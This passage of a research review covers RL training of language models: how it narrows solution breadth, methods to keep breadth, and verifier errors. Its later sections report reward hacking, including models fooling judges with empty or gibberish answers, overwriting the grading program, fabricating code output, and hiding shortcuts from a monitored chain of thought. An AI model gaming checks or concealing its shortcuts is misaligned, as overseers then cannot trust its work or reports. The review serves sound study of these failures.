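Pass@32 nevertheless rose from 23% to 29%. The model tried fewer ideas but took each one further, which was enough to solve a few more problems. A version trained with a bonus for unusual correct solutions backtracked about as often as the model had before reinforcement learning, and its pass@32 reached 36%. This suggests that the loss of backtracking hurt performance, but it can't account for most of the difference in pass@32. On the 16 problems that only this version solved, just 3 of its 24 successful attempts contained the recovery patterns the researchers were looking for.

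Pass@k includes the benefit of switching approaches within a chain of reasoning, because it scores a sample only once it is finished. Where a trained model solves fewer problems than its base model at large k, as in many of Yue and colleagues' comparisons, this switching has not made up for the similarity between samples. Counts of approaches can miss the benefit, because a chain that tries three ideas and succeeds with the last may count only once. They could therefore exaggerate the narrowing in models that reason at length. This is less of a concern for Lee and colleagues' small models, which had a limit of 4,096 tokens, than it would be for the long-reasoning systems now in use.

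### Whether "fast" is the right word

RLVR can make responses longer or shorter. DeepSeek-R1-Zero's attempts grew longer, but in *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research* (2026), a model trained to propose research ideas wrote shorter and shorter chains of thought. Its proposals also became far less varied, and late in training 119 of 128 sampled proposals were one of two ideas. Details of the reward can determine whether responses shorten. On one task in *Limits of Generalization in RLVR* (2025), responses quickly became shorter when only the answer earned a reward. Adding a reward for format kept them near their original length, with similar accuracy.

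*What Outcome RL Buys* (Yang, 2026) compared 20 published RL-trained models with the reasoning models they started from and found that response length depends largely on the token limit during training. Models trained with a short limit learn to finish within it, as the second version of ProRL did at about 8,000 tokens, while models trained with a long limit learn to write more. Open-Reasoner-Zero-7B finished 65% of its attempts within 2,000 tokens, compared with 98% for its base model.

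Reinforcement learning under a short token limit can mostly teach models to finish in fewer tokens. In Yang's comparisons at limits of 4,000 and 8,000 tokens, finishing within the limit accounted for 82% of the change in accuracy. On problems where RL-trained models had the advantage at 4,000 tokens, they scored 68% and their starting models scored 44%. The starting models reached 80% on these problems when given 64,000 tokens, so they had needed more tokens to finish.

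Shorter reasoning is not necessarily more careless. In an 8-billion-parameter model that Yang trained, words such as "wait" and "actually" became half as common, while accuracy stayed the same on problems that the model finished both before and after training. Of the 20 published models, 16 had trained under limits that their starting models rarely reached. All 16 became more accurate on the physics problems they finished, but 7 of them finished less often than before.

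## Training methods meant to preserve breadth

Researchers have tried to preserve breadth with Clip-Cov, KL-Cov, base anchoring and weight averaging. Other methods change the reward, the form of the KL penalty, the solutions the model learns from, or the model's parameters during sampling. Researchers usually compare these methods with GRPO, whose pass@k at large k often ends up below the base model's. A method can therefore beat GRPO and still lose solutions the base model could find. It can also match the base model's pass@k while using fewer approaches per problem.

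### Pass@k as the objective

In *Pass@K Policy Optimization*, Walder and Karkhanis (2025) trained models to maximize pass@k instead of pass@1. If a model solves a problem with probability p, its pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)^k, and a small increase in p raises pass@k by k(1 − p)^(k−1) times that increase. At k = 1, this multiplier is 1 for every problem. At k = 8, it is 7.5 for a problem the model solves 1% of the time, 3.8 at 10%, 0.06 at 50% and almost zero at 90%. A small gain on a problem the model solves 1% of the time therefore counts about 120 times as much as the same gain on one it solves half the time. *Advantage Shaping as Surrogate Reward Maximization* (2025) derives a similar shift towards hard problems for pass@k versions of GRPO.

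Since p is unknown, the training program works from the samples. As the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) explains, each correct sample's weight is the share of all possible sets of k samples in which it is the only correct one. With 16 samples and k = 8, a lone correct sample gets 0.5. If four are correct, each gets 0.06, and if ten or more are correct, each gets 0. At k = 1, each correct sample gets 0.0625 however many are correct. If all 16 fail, the model still learns nothing from the problem.

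Pass@k training can prevent updates on problems a model already solves. But it doesn't reward a second correct approach, because pass@k doesn't measure variety among correct solutions.

The table compares ordinary training (k = 1) with pass@8 training. Figures are percentages averaged over three runs. Walder and Karkhanis used the easier part of ARC-AGI-1, a set of puzzles about patterns in coloured grids.

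| Model and test | Pass@1, k = 1 training | Pass@1, k = 8 training | Pass@16, k = 1 training | Pass@16, k = 8 training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B, MATH | 22.2 | 20.7 | 42.6 | 48.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, MATH | 51.2 | 48.6 | 56.8 | 61.9 |
| Gemma 2 9B, programming | 37.7 | 35.8 | 61.0 | 71.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, programming | 67.4 | 63.6 | 72.8 | 79.3 |
| Gemma 2 9B, ARC-AGI-1 | 2.0 | 26.7 | 8.2 | 44.5 |
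| Llama 3.1 8B, ARC-AGI-1 | 3.3 | 29.7 | 8.0 | 43.1 |

Pass@8 training lowered pass@1 by 1.5 to 4 points in mathematics and programming. On the ARC puzzles, where ordinary training stalled, pass@8 training improved both measures. Gemma solved 84% of the training puzzles at least once during pass@8 training, compared with 12% during ordinary training. This is good evidence that the method finds solutions that ordinary training misses. But the comparison stops at 16 attempts and leaves out the base model, so it doesn't show whether the method keeps the base model's rare solutions.

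The programming results for Llama after ordinary training also can't all describe one model. A second attempt raised its score by only 0.07 points. Later attempts can't add more on average than the second, so 16 attempts should reach at most 68.4%, but the published score is 72.8%. The scores for different numbers of attempts may come from different checkpoints or separate sets of samples.

The change to the reward needs almost no extra compute. Walder and Karkhanis also found that starting with k = 8 and switching to k = 1 after 1,500 steps kept much of the gain in pass@k without lowering pass@1.

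Training for pass@16 may not be the best way to raise pass@16. In a maze test reported in *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning*, a model trained on the logarithm of the success rate did better than one trained for pass@16 at every k measured, including 16. One possible reason is that the logarithm weights each problem by 1/p, where p is its success rate. Under this weighting, a problem solved half the time still has a weight of 2, which may keep the model learning from problems of medium difficulty.

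### Rewards for rare strategies

Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding the Rare*, give a correct sample more credit when few other samples for the same problem use its strategy:

1. The model writes eight samples, and the program computes their advantages as in GRPO.
2. A larger model from the same family sorts all eight, right and wrong, into clusters by strategy. For a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, the judge has 72 billion parameters.
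3. The program divides each advantage by f^α, where f is the size of the sample's cluster and α, between 0 and 1, sets the strength of the effect.

Suppose seven of eight samples use algebra, and three of those seven are correct. The eighth uses a diagram and is also correct. GRPO gives each correct sample an advantage of +1. With α = 1, the advantage falls to +0.14 for each correct algebra sample and stays at +1 for the diagram sample.

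The formula shrinks penalties in the same way, which discourages exploration. If the diagram attempt had failed, it would have received its full penalty, while each failed algebra attempt would have received one seventh of its penalty.

Hu and colleagues report pass@k averaged over a range of k. On AIME problems, the average for k from 1 to 256 was 30.2% for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct before reinforcement learning, 27.3% after GRPO and 33.5% after the new method. On mathematics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, the new method and the untrained model tied at 29.1%. For k up to 128, the new method averaged 22.0% and the untrained model 20.2%, so the untrained model must have averaged about two points higher for k from 129 to 256.

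They also compared the model's solutions to 20 AIME problems with published human solutions. Within 32 samples, the trained model used more of the human methods than the untrained model on four problems and equally many on the other 16. On one geometry problem, it used all five known methods, while the untrained model used two. This suggests a gain in breadth, but a more accurate model also produces more correct samples in which a method can appear. The comparison did not include a GRPO-trained model.

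In Lee and colleagues' experiment, a similar bonus left their smaller model with fewer approaches than GRPO did when an independent judge counted them, which is a reason for caution. Hu and colleagues used much larger judges, which may help, but a larger judge adds compute because it has to read every group of samples during training.

### Reversing the KL penalty

The usual KL penalty, reverse KL, averages over the trained model's own samples, while forward KL averages over the base model's samples. In *The Choice of Divergence*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) argue that this difference largely determines whether a model keeps its less common solutions.

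Suppose a base model solves a problem with algebra 80% of the time and with a diagram 20% of the time. If the trained model uses the diagram with probability q and algebra otherwise, the two penalties are:

- **Reverse KL:** (1 − q) × ln((1 − q)/0.8) + q × ln(q/0.2)
- **Forward KL:** 0.8 × ln(0.8/(1 − q)) + 0.2 × ln(0.2/q)

| Trained model's probability of using the diagram | Reverse KL | Forward KL |
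|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0 | 0 |
| 2% | 0.15 | 0.30 |
| 0.02% | 0.22 | 1.20 |
| 0.0002% | 0.22 | 2.12 |
| 0% | 0.22 | infinite |

Reverse KL is measured on the trained model's own samples, so it levels off once the model stops producing samples that use the diagram. With the weight of 0.01 that Li and colleagues used for reverse KL, the penalty for dropping the diagram altogether is 0.002, compared with a reward of 1 for a correct answer. Forward KL is measured on the base model's samples, one in five of which uses the diagram, and the penalty on those samples keeps growing as the trained model becomes less likely to produce them.

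Li and colleagues apply forward KL only to questions the base model already answers well. They draw eight samples per question from the base model. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, they protect a question if at least six of these samples are correct and one further sample is also correct. The model trains with forward KL on the protected questions and with ordinary reinforcement learning, without a penalty, on the rest. Base anchoring instead protects questions on which all eight base samples fail.

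The Llama model was trained to write database queries in SQL, using the BIRD dataset. It was then tested on BIRD, on unfamiliar databases in another test, Spider, and on mathematics. The first column of results uses the model's most likely answer, and the last averages pass@8, pass@16 or pass@64 over six tests.

| Training | BIRD, one answer | BIRD, pass@16 | Spider, pass@16 | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
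| Base model | 42.4 | 75.0 | 93.2 | 60.4 |
| GRPO | 58.5 | 67.7 | 80.6 | 52.4 |
| Reverse KL | 60.0 | 71.8 | 80.6 | 48.5 |
| Forward KL | 60.4 | 71.6 | 85.7 | 61.0 |

On BIRD, the direction of the KL penalty made no real difference at 16 attempts, and both versions scored below the base model. On problems outside the training data, forward KL mostly prevented the model from forgetting what it could already do.

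Li and colleagues applied a variant based on the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric relative of KL, to every training question. With 16 attempts, the model reached 76.6% on BIRD, slightly above the base model, but its accuracy with one answer fell to 57.4%, below GRPO's.

Both the penalty and how the method divides the questions seem to matter. With the same division but a very small penalty weight, the Jensen–Shannon version scored 80.8% on Spider at 16 attempts, about the same as GRPO. The method needs little extra compute because the base model generates its samples before training and does not have to run during it.

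### Replaying an archive of solutions

Since the base model's probabilities are fixed, minimizing forward KL over its stored solutions amounts to training the model to imitate them. Solutions drawn at random come mostly from the base model's favourite approaches, so Moussa, Lee and Kumar (2026), in *ELITEREPLAY*, search for a more varied set:

1. The base model, Qwen3.5-4B-Base, writes eight SQL queries for each of 1,000 BIRD questions, and a program keeps those that return the correct result.
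2. A second language model labels each query's approach. The program combines the label with structural features, such as joins and subqueries, to assign the query to a cell.
3. In eight more rounds, the program prompts the base model to try approaches that the archive lacks. It keeps the shortest correct query in each cell.
4. During GRPO, the model also learns to imitate archived queries. The imitation loss has a weight of 5% and the GRPO loss 95%.

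To measure breadth, Moussa and colleagues identify each correct query's strategy from its grammatical structure, without using the labels that guided the search. For each question, they draw 128 samples from each model and calculate strategy retention, the share of the base model's correct strategies that the trained model also produces. If the base model uses a join, a subquery and a ranking, and the trained model uses a join and something new, retention is one third. They average retention over questions on which the base model found at least two correct strategies.

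The table compares methods on BIRD. The paper gives a pass@1 range for the main methods rather than separate figures for GRPO and MaxRL (which trains on the logarithm of the success rate).

| Training | Pass@1 | Pass@128 | Correct strategies in 128 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 25.3 | 73.6 | – |
| GRPO | 52–56 | 67.9 | 3.0 |
| MaxRL | 52–56 | 73.7 | 6.2 |
| Imitating the archive, then GRPO | 56.9 | 68.5 | 3.0 |
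| Replaying random base-model solutions | 51.7 | 75.6 | 7.4 |
| EliteReplay | 52.5 | 74.8 | 9.1 |

MaxRL and EliteReplay have almost the same pass@128, but EliteReplay uses about 50% more strategies than MaxRL. Replaying random solutions was enough to preserve pass@128, so the archive mainly adds variety on each question. Imitating the archive only before GRPO had no lasting benefit for pass@128 or the number of strategies.

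EliteReplay retained 62% of the base model's strategies, while the other published methods in the comparison retained 34% to 39%. One of these was Li and colleagues' forward KL, but the version tested protected only 301 of the 5,000 training questions. Even resampling the base model would not reproduce all its strategies, because a strategy it uses once in 128 attempts has a 63% chance of appearing in a new set of 128. The true loss under EliteReplay is therefore probably smaller than 38%.

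The extra variety is also useful for ambiguous questions, such as those in AmbiQT, which each have two valid readings. A request for a department's employees, for example, might mean its current staff or everyone who ever worked there. Within 128 samples, the base model covered both readings on 37.0% of questions, EliteReplay on 27.0% and GRPO on 4.2%. EliteReplay therefore preserved much but not all of the base model's breadth, and its small lead over the base model in pass@128 is weak evidence of new solutions.

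The strategy counts are imperfect because two queries with different grammar may express much the same idea, and a wrong query can return the correct result on the test database by luck. Building the archive required a labelling model and 72,000 samples, compared with about 102,000 samples for GRPO itself. Replay also appears to reduce accuracy slightly, since raising its weight from 2% to 15% lowered pass@1 from 53.4% to 50.3%.

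### Varied examples before reinforcement learning

Gurung, Whitammer and Lapata (2026), in *Strategically Diverse Sampling for Self-Training*, change only the data used for supervised fine-tuning, which comes before reinforcement learning. In their method GROOT, the model builds a tree of possible decisions for a problem, such as which algorithm and data structure to use, and picks several paths through it. A separate prompt then gives the model one path as a hidden instruction, and the model writes a solution as if it had thought of the approach itself. In their second method, adapted from earlier work, the model writes a simple list of approaches instead of a tree.

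Researchers tested GROOT by training Qwen3-4B-Instruct on programming problems that the model had solved at most twice in 64 attempts. With four samples per problem, the model solved 155 of the 1,833 training problems when GROOT suggested approaches, compared with 42 under ordinary sampling. The model could therefore write some solutions that it rarely reached without a suggested approach.

They fine-tuned the models on the correct solutions, then trained them with MaxRL. The next table shows percentages on similarly hard problems from two other programming tests, averaged over three reinforcement learning runs.

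| Fine-tuning data | Pass@1 before RL | Pass@64 before RL | Pass@1 after RL | Pass@64 after RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.2 | 5.2 | 0.8 | 11.4 |
| Ordinary samples | 0.2 | 5.2 | 0.7 | 10.9 |
| Tree of decisions (GROOT) | 1.4 | 15.5 | 2.0 | 18.0 |
| List of approaches | 1.8 | 17.5 | 1.7 | 16.0 |

Incorrect solutions also contributed to the improvement. Fine-tuning on only the incorrect solutions from GROOT gave a pass@64 of 12.8% before reinforcement learning. Fine-tuning on correct solutions from ordinary sampling gave 7.9%, even with 64 samples per problem and a higher temperature.

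The choice of test problems made apparent new solutions more likely in these results. The researchers chose problems that the original model almost always failed, so a model with different strengths could solve more of them while failing others that the original model could solve. They also judged breadth mainly by pass@k and did not count the approaches that remained after reinforcement learning.

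Whether the benefit lasts is also uncertain. With a second model, Nemotron 3 Nano 4B, all the starting points reached similar performance after reinforcement learning, although training on varied data first made this faster. Moussa and colleagues likewise found that the benefit of varied fine-tuning data disappeared under GRPO. Gurung and colleagues' use of MaxRL and their focus on hard problems may explain why the benefit lasted in Qwen3. The method's main extra requirement is one planning request per problem.

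### Adding noise to the parameters

Raising the temperature doesn't change the order of a model's token probabilities. If a token that starts an algebraic step is more likely than one that starts a diagram, it stays more likely at any temperature above zero. Random changes to the model's parameters can reverse that order, and the same changes stay in place for a whole solution.

*Parameter Exploration for RLVR via Variational Learning* (Venkatkrishna, Daheim and Gurevych, 2026) uses such noise only during training. Variational learning estimates a best value for each parameter and how much that parameter can vary. In the paper's best version, C3PO, four copies of the model with different noise each write four samples for a problem. GRPO then compares all 16 samples and updates the underlying model.

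Across six mathematics tests, C3PO raised average pass@1 from 43.0% under GRPO to 44.0% for OLMo-3 7B, and from 45.4% to 46.9% for Qwen2.5-Math-7B. On a programming test, the OLMo model improved from 13.8% to 15.2%. The models had all gone through supervised fine-tuning first.

To measure exploration, Venkatkrishna and colleagues counted the training problems for which only C3PO found a correct solution, then subtracted those for which only GRPO did. The difference favored C3PO throughout training. But a more accurate model would also do better on this measure, even without exploring more widely. Venkatkrishna and colleagues report no results at large k and argue that pass@k after training is a poor measure of exploration during it. The method therefore helps a model find solutions to learn from, but the experiments don't show whether it keeps the base model's solutions.

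Training the four copies took about 1.5 times as long as GRPO because the software had to keep switching between them, even though they generated no more samples in total. The amount of noise also needs careful tuning. With the OLMo model, C3PO's training collapsed at ten times the usual noise variance, and its accuracy was lower than GRPO's at a tenth of the usual variance.

### Larger models and published recipes

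Most of this evidence comes from models with 4 to 9 billion parameters. EliteReplay's results come from a single 4-billion-parameter model trained to write SQL. Li and colleagues also trained a 32-billion-parameter SQL model, but they mainly highlight its accuracy when it gives one answer per question.

Researchers at Tencent ran a larger test in *Low-probability Tokens Sustain Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Reward* (Huang, Xu and colleagues, 2025). They tried to protect rare but useful tokens, such as "wait" or "perhaps", which can start a new line of reasoning. If a rare token in a failed sample had at least 2% of the probability of the most likely token, a forward KL penalty limits how far training can lower the rare token's probability.

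With this method, Qwen3-14B-Base averaged 60.2% accuracy on five mathematics tests, 2.7 points above earlier methods. Huang and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-32B for 3,000 steps, using 81,204 GPU-hours, without a collapse. These results measure accuracy and stability, so they don't show how many of the base model's approaches remained after training.

The published recipes for DeepSeek-R1-Zero and ProRL do little to preserve the original base model's solutions, because both use a weak KL penalty and reset it during training. Walder and Karkhanis, of Google DeepMind, tested pass@k training on small open models, so their work is not evidence that Google trains Gemini this way.

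## Training with a verifier that makes mistakes

Pass@k training, bonuses for rare strategies and archives of past solutions all rely on a verifier to separate correct solutions from incorrect ones. Real verifiers accept some wrong answers and reject some right ones. The effect on training depends largely on whether these mistakes are random or caused by something the model can control, such as its wording.

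### Random errors

Let p be the chance that a sample is correct, a the chance that the verifier accepts a wrong sample (a false positive), and b the chance that it rejects a correct one (a false negative). Correct samples contribute p(1 − b) to the expected reward and wrong ones contribute (1 − p)a. The total is

a + (1 − a − b)p

For example, a verifier might accept wrong answers with probability a = 0.1 and reject correct ones with probability b = 0.2. If the model's probability p of answering correctly then rises from 0.3 to 0.4, its expected reward rises from 0.31 to 0.38. The gain is 0.07, compared with 0.10 under a perfect verifier. Being right more often increases the expected reward as long as a + b is less than 1. If a + b equals 1, correct and wrong answers earn the same expected reward, and if it is greater than 1, wrong answers earn more.

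*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies of verifier errors, points out that when GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward, it cancels the constant that wrongly accepted answers add to the expected reward. GRPO then divides by the standard deviation, which changes the signal again and leaves hard problems with a larger loss. If the verifier accepts 10% of wrong answers and rejects 10% of correct ones, and the groups are large, these errors shrink the gap between the average advantages of correct and wrong samples from 2.0 to 1.6 on a problem the model solves half the time. On a problem it solves 10% of the time, the gap shrinks from 3.3 to 2.1.

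Experiments generally show that models tolerate random errors. In one that Gupta and Joshi review, Lv and colleagues reversed the rewards on 40% of the training questions, and Qwen2.5-7B still improved from 4.8% to 72.0% on MATH500, compared with 75.9% when all the rewards were correct. Most of that improvement may have been in following the prompt and answer format, because *From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) reports a score of 64.6% for the same base model on that test. However, Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when Lv and colleagues reversed 30% of the rewards, although the formula predicts only slower learning.

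False positives also seem to do more harm than the formula implies. In a programming experiment by Rad and colleagues, 1 − a − b was 0.3 in two runs. The run with mostly false negatives reached a score of 16.0, and the run with mostly false positives reached 14.6. A run with a correct verifier reached 20.8.

### Errors that depend on style

Suppose a model makes eight attempts at a problem and all are wrong. The verifier accepts two of them, which are polished arguments, and rejects the other six, including one that ends with an honest "I could not solve this". As in the earlier example with two accepted samples out of eight, each polished attempt gets an advantage of +1.73 and the honest one gets −0.58. A correct verifier would have rejected all eight, so every advantage would have been zero and the group would not have changed the model.

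If the verifier had accepted two of the eight at random, a different pair would gain each time, and over many groups no style would benefit. When it accepts wrong answers because they are polished, every such group reinforces polish, so the false-positive rate rises during training. If the verifier accepts every polished wrong answer and rejects the rest, its false-positive rate goes from 5% to 80% as polished answers grow from 5% to 80% of wrong answers, although the verifier itself has not changed.

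Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, tested this with sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, where they could build each kind of error into an otherwise perfect verifier. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo-3 7B for 500 steps. Random errors at rates of 20% and 50% mostly delayed learning. Errors that followed a pattern had more varied effects:

- **Accepting any answer containing "Certainly":** The model began its answers with the word and mostly kept reasoning correctly. Accuracy stalled at 64.3%, compared with 85.6% under a correct verifier, by the figures in Gupta and Joshi's review.
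- **Accepting any answer containing "python":** The model wrote Python-like code and then made up its output. Accuracy fell to 0.6%.
- **Accepting near misses:** By about step 50, the verifier was accepting almost every wrong answer, and learning stalled. Accepting near misses on only one side of the true value led to worse results, although the verifier then made fewer errors at the start.
- **Rejecting every answer in English:** Qwen learned to answer in Chinese. OLMo inserted repetitive English words that confused the language detector. Both then went on to improve at arithmetic.

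Egashira and colleagues explain the difference between the two words by the outputs in which they tend to appear. For each phrase, they averaged the advantages that a correct verifier would have given the model's outputs containing it. If a phrase was common before training and this average was negative, rewarding it led to collapse. If the average was positive, accuracy levelled off. Rare phrases with a negative average usually became rarer and did no harm.

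Using the perfect verifier on one step in ten meant that training was delayed instead of stalling, but preventing collapse required using it on every second step. In most cases the model still produced the rewarded pattern and learned to combine it with correct reasoning.

Of these results, the "python" one is the closest to fabrication, because the model presented invented output as the result of running code. But the researchers had planted the error, and it is easy to see in an arithmetic task. Whether this happens in ordinary training depends on which errors real verifiers make.

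### How often verifiers are wrong

Answer matchers, the programs that compare a final answer with the known one, mostly err by rejecting correct answers. Huang and colleagues used GPT-4o, whose labels agreed closely with human ones, to label which of 8,000 responses to mathematics problems matched the reference answer. Three common matchers were right more than 99% of the time when they accepted an answer from a strong reasoning model. But they accepted only 86% of correct answers on average, and 78% on the hardest dataset. They rejected more correct answers from stronger models, which solve problems whose answers are harder to compare. On general science questions, one matcher accepted only 47% of correct answers.

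Many of these rejections are caused by differences in notation. Gupta and Joshi describe an audit that rewrote reference answers in mathematically equivalent forms. A matcher accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the rewritten answers, depending on its configuration.

Unit tests more often err in the other direction, accepting wrong programs because the tests are incomplete. In another audit in the review, an automated attacker found a patch known to be incorrect that passed the tests on 28.5% of sampled software-repair tasks from SWE-bench Verified. Such gaps do not always affect training. When researchers trained a model on the incomplete tests in the programming dataset MBPP, training reward rose 8.4 points more than it should have, but accuracy on new problems hardly changed. False positives did not become more common over 800 steps.

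Developers use language models as verifiers where rule-based checks fail. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) found a strong model verifier most valuable when the training answers were hard to check. But these verifiers accept more wrong answers than rule-based ones do. In one comparison on MATH500, a rule-based matcher rejected 10.4% of correct answers and accepted no wrong ones, while a language model rejected 16.2% of correct answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones. If these errors were random, the factor 1 − a − b, where a and b are the two error rates, would be 0.90 for the matcher and 0.50 for the language model.

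A verifier's mistakes follow patterns. In *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) found that language models used as verifiers can accept a lone colon or a stock opening such as "Thought Process:" as a correct answer. Llama-3-70B accepted such inputs 80.6% of the time on average, GPT-4o 14.6% and OpenAI's o1 6.0%.

### Training runs that exploited the verifier

Huang and colleagues then trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on the DeepScaleR mathematics problems, using verifiers to provide the reward. A matcher checked each answer first, and a language model rechecked the answers the matcher rejected. With an ordinary 1.5-billion-parameter model as the second checker, average accuracy on six tests peaked at 57.3%, compared with 55.0% for the matcher alone.

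The researchers expected a better checker to help more, so they fine-tuned the small model to verify answers. Among answers the matcher had rejected, the share of correct ones the checker recognized rose from 49% to 62%, and the answers it accepted were more often correct. Yet the model trained with this checker peaked at only 55.6%. After about 450 training iterations, the reward rose sharply while GPT-4o's ratings of the same answers fell steeply. The model had learned to answer with a single character such as "{" or with long stretches of gibberish, which the fine-tuned checker accepted.

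A verifier that gives its verdict without first writing out reasoning held up better. With a 3-billion-parameter verifier of this kind, the training reward stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's assessment. Huang and colleagues suggest that a verifier that writes out its reasoning is easier to steer because misleading text in the answer can influence that reasoning. Many of their deliberate attacks also fooled the ordinary 1.5-billion-parameter verifier. The model in training never found these weaknesses, but a stronger model might have.

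Later experiments in Gupta and Joshi's review show similar failures:

- With a judge that gave only a yes-or-no verdict, 5 of 10 runs on MATH collapsed, mostly into empty answers. Retraining the judge on the exploits prevented the collapses, but a fresh search found new ones.
- On logic puzzles that asked for a general rule, the checker tested only whether the model labelled the examples correctly. Some RL-trained models listed the labels instead of finding a rule, in one case on up to 74% of the hard puzzles.
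- When a model could overwrite the program that graded its code, it eventually did so in 99.9% of attempts. It then solved 1.2% of the problems properly.

These runs confirm that reinforcement learning finds outputs that a verifier wrongly accepts and makes them more common. They are weaker evidence that it produces confident, plausible-looking arguments, because the models learned whatever worked on their particular checker, such as an empty answer or a lone bracket, which would not persuade anyone.

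Two other results in the review concern style more directly. In one, researchers trained a model against a process reward model, which scores individual steps of reasoning. Rephrasing the trained model's responses removed 43% of its gain in reward. If rephrasing preserved the meaning, much of what the model had learned was wording that the reward model scored highly. In the other, researchers trained a model against judges that reason before giving a verdict. Its answers received undeservedly high scores from both those judges and the stronger judge meant to check the results, and won 89.6% of comparisons on a creative writing test. Similarly, Lee and colleagues' diversity bonus led to solutions that only the judge used in training recognized as different.

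### Automated graders of proofs

Polished but flawed arguments are a greater danger with proofs, which may have no final answer to match. *QEDBENCH* (Gonzalez, Amiri Bavandpour and colleagues, 2026) compared language-model graders with human experts on 272 problems from advanced undergraduate and early graduate mathematics. Five models wrote proofs, and 48 experts spent more than 1,000 hours marking them on a scale from 0 to 1. Seven language models graded the same proofs. A proof passed if it scored at least 0.9, which meant it was complete apart from minor gaps in the writing.

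The table gives percentages for three of the graders. The approximate figures in the last column follow from the other columns.

| Grader | All proofs passed | Flawed proofs passed | Sound proofs failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human experts | 67.7 | – | – |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 72.2 | 39.6 | 12.3 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 74.1 | 38.0 | about 9 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 90.2 | 74.8 | about 2 |

DeepSeek-V3's pass rate was the closest to the experts', but only because the proofs it wrongly passed and those it wrongly failed partly cancelled out. It passed four in ten of the proofs that the experts failed. GPT-5.2 Pro, the most accurate grader overall, passed almost as large a share of them.

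These error rates would matter most on hard problems. If a model proves 5% of the theorems it attempts and GPT-5.2 Pro checks its proofs with the error rates above, about nine in ten of the proofs that pass will be flawed. Filtering the proofs this way would still raise the share of sound ones from 5% to 11%, but rewarding the model for every proof that passes would mostly reinforce proofs with gaps.

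The graders' errors also varied by subject. In combinatorics, Llama 4 Maverick scored proofs 0.36 higher than the experts on average, and Qwen 2.5 Max scored them 0.30 higher. In complex analysis, DeepSeek-V3 and Grok 4 scored proofs about 0.15 lower than the experts, who accepted routine steps without a full derivation. Giving GPT-5.2 Pro a more demanding marking scheme hardly changed how well its scores matched the experts'.

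Gonzalez and colleagues attribute some of the leniency to authoritative-looking formatting. Qwen 2.5 Max and Llama 4 Maverick favoured proofs with more mathematical typesetting, but the correlations were only 0.17 and 0.16, which would explain less than 3% of the variation. GPT-5.2 Pro showed no such preference and still passed 38% of the flawed proofs. Some of these were nearly correct, because a proof the experts scored at 0.75 counted as a failure. The graders' leniency therefore came more from missing real gaps than from formatting. The study measures leniency that a model could exploit, but it did not train a model against these graders to test whether it would.

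### Gains from random rewards

*Spurious Rewards* (2025) reported that training Qwen2.5-Math-7B on random rewards raised its MATH500 accuracy by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. Random rewards are equivalent to a verifier that accepts every sample with the same probability, so the expected reward does not depend on correctness and a model should learn nothing useful from it. Rewarding wrong answers also raised the Qwen model's scores. Llama and OLMo-2 models improved little or got worse, and most of the gains disappeared on AIME 2025.

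*Spurious Rewards* attributes the gains to GRPO's clipping rule. Random rewards push each token's probability up and down equally often, but a 20% clipping limit restricts decreases more than increases for likely tokens. If a token starts at 0.9, clipping stops further pushes downward once it has fallen to 0.72, but never stops pushes upward, because the upper limit would be 1.08, which is above the maximum probability of 1. Likely tokens therefore tend to become more likely, which is sharpening in the strict sense. On this account, training amplified the model's existing habit of reasoning in code, which happened to help.

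This explanation is hard to reconcile with Nguyen and colleagues' finding that Qwen2.5-Math models used code less after GRPO with correct rewards. The two experiments may have used different prompts and settings, though.

*Reasoning or Memorization?*, a reply published at the AAAI conference in 2026, argues that Qwen2.5-Math-7B had already seen the test problems. Given the first 60% of a MATH500 problem, the model completed the rest word for word 54.6% of the time, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. On a new test that the model could not have seen, only correct rewards gave stable gains. Random rewards may therefore have helped the model recall memorized answers.

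Other researchers calculate that the bias from clipping is too small to produce the effect. They also report gains from random rewards in models outside the Qwen family, which memorization by Qwen cannot explain. They attribute the gains to how strong the model already was. Gupta and Joshi consider the question open because the studies used different prompts, clipping settings and models.

The contamination evidence is strong enough to reduce confidence in other results. Of the 46 studies in the review that trained a model, 44 used a Qwen model. An experiment that finds noisy rewards nearly as good as correct ones on MATH500 may partly be measuring what the model remembers. Tu and colleagues recommend treating contaminated benchmarks as tests of memorization rather than as evidence of reasoning.

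### A penalty that reached the written reasoning

A verifier can also fail by checking the wrong text. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a Google training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts (getting the reward without doing the task as intended) accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the details from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). The run was small and did not contribute to any released model.

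During training, words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while features of its solutions that suggest shortcuts became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Combined with the 26% increase, this implies that unmentioned shortcuts became about four times as common.

The advantage formula shows how this can happen. If two samples take the same shortcut and only one mentions it, the penalty lowers the reward of the one that mentions it. Training then makes the model less likely to mention the shortcut, which can still earn its reward. In a comparable run where the penalty could no longer affect the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, which is good evidence that the penalty suppressed them.

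This is one small run, but it is a clearer case of misleading text than the empty answers and brackets, because the model's reasoning came to look more honest while its solutions became less honest. If a verifier penalized expressions of doubt, the same process could make a chain of thought look more certain than the search behind it, though Google's run did not test this.

### Verifier errors and breadth

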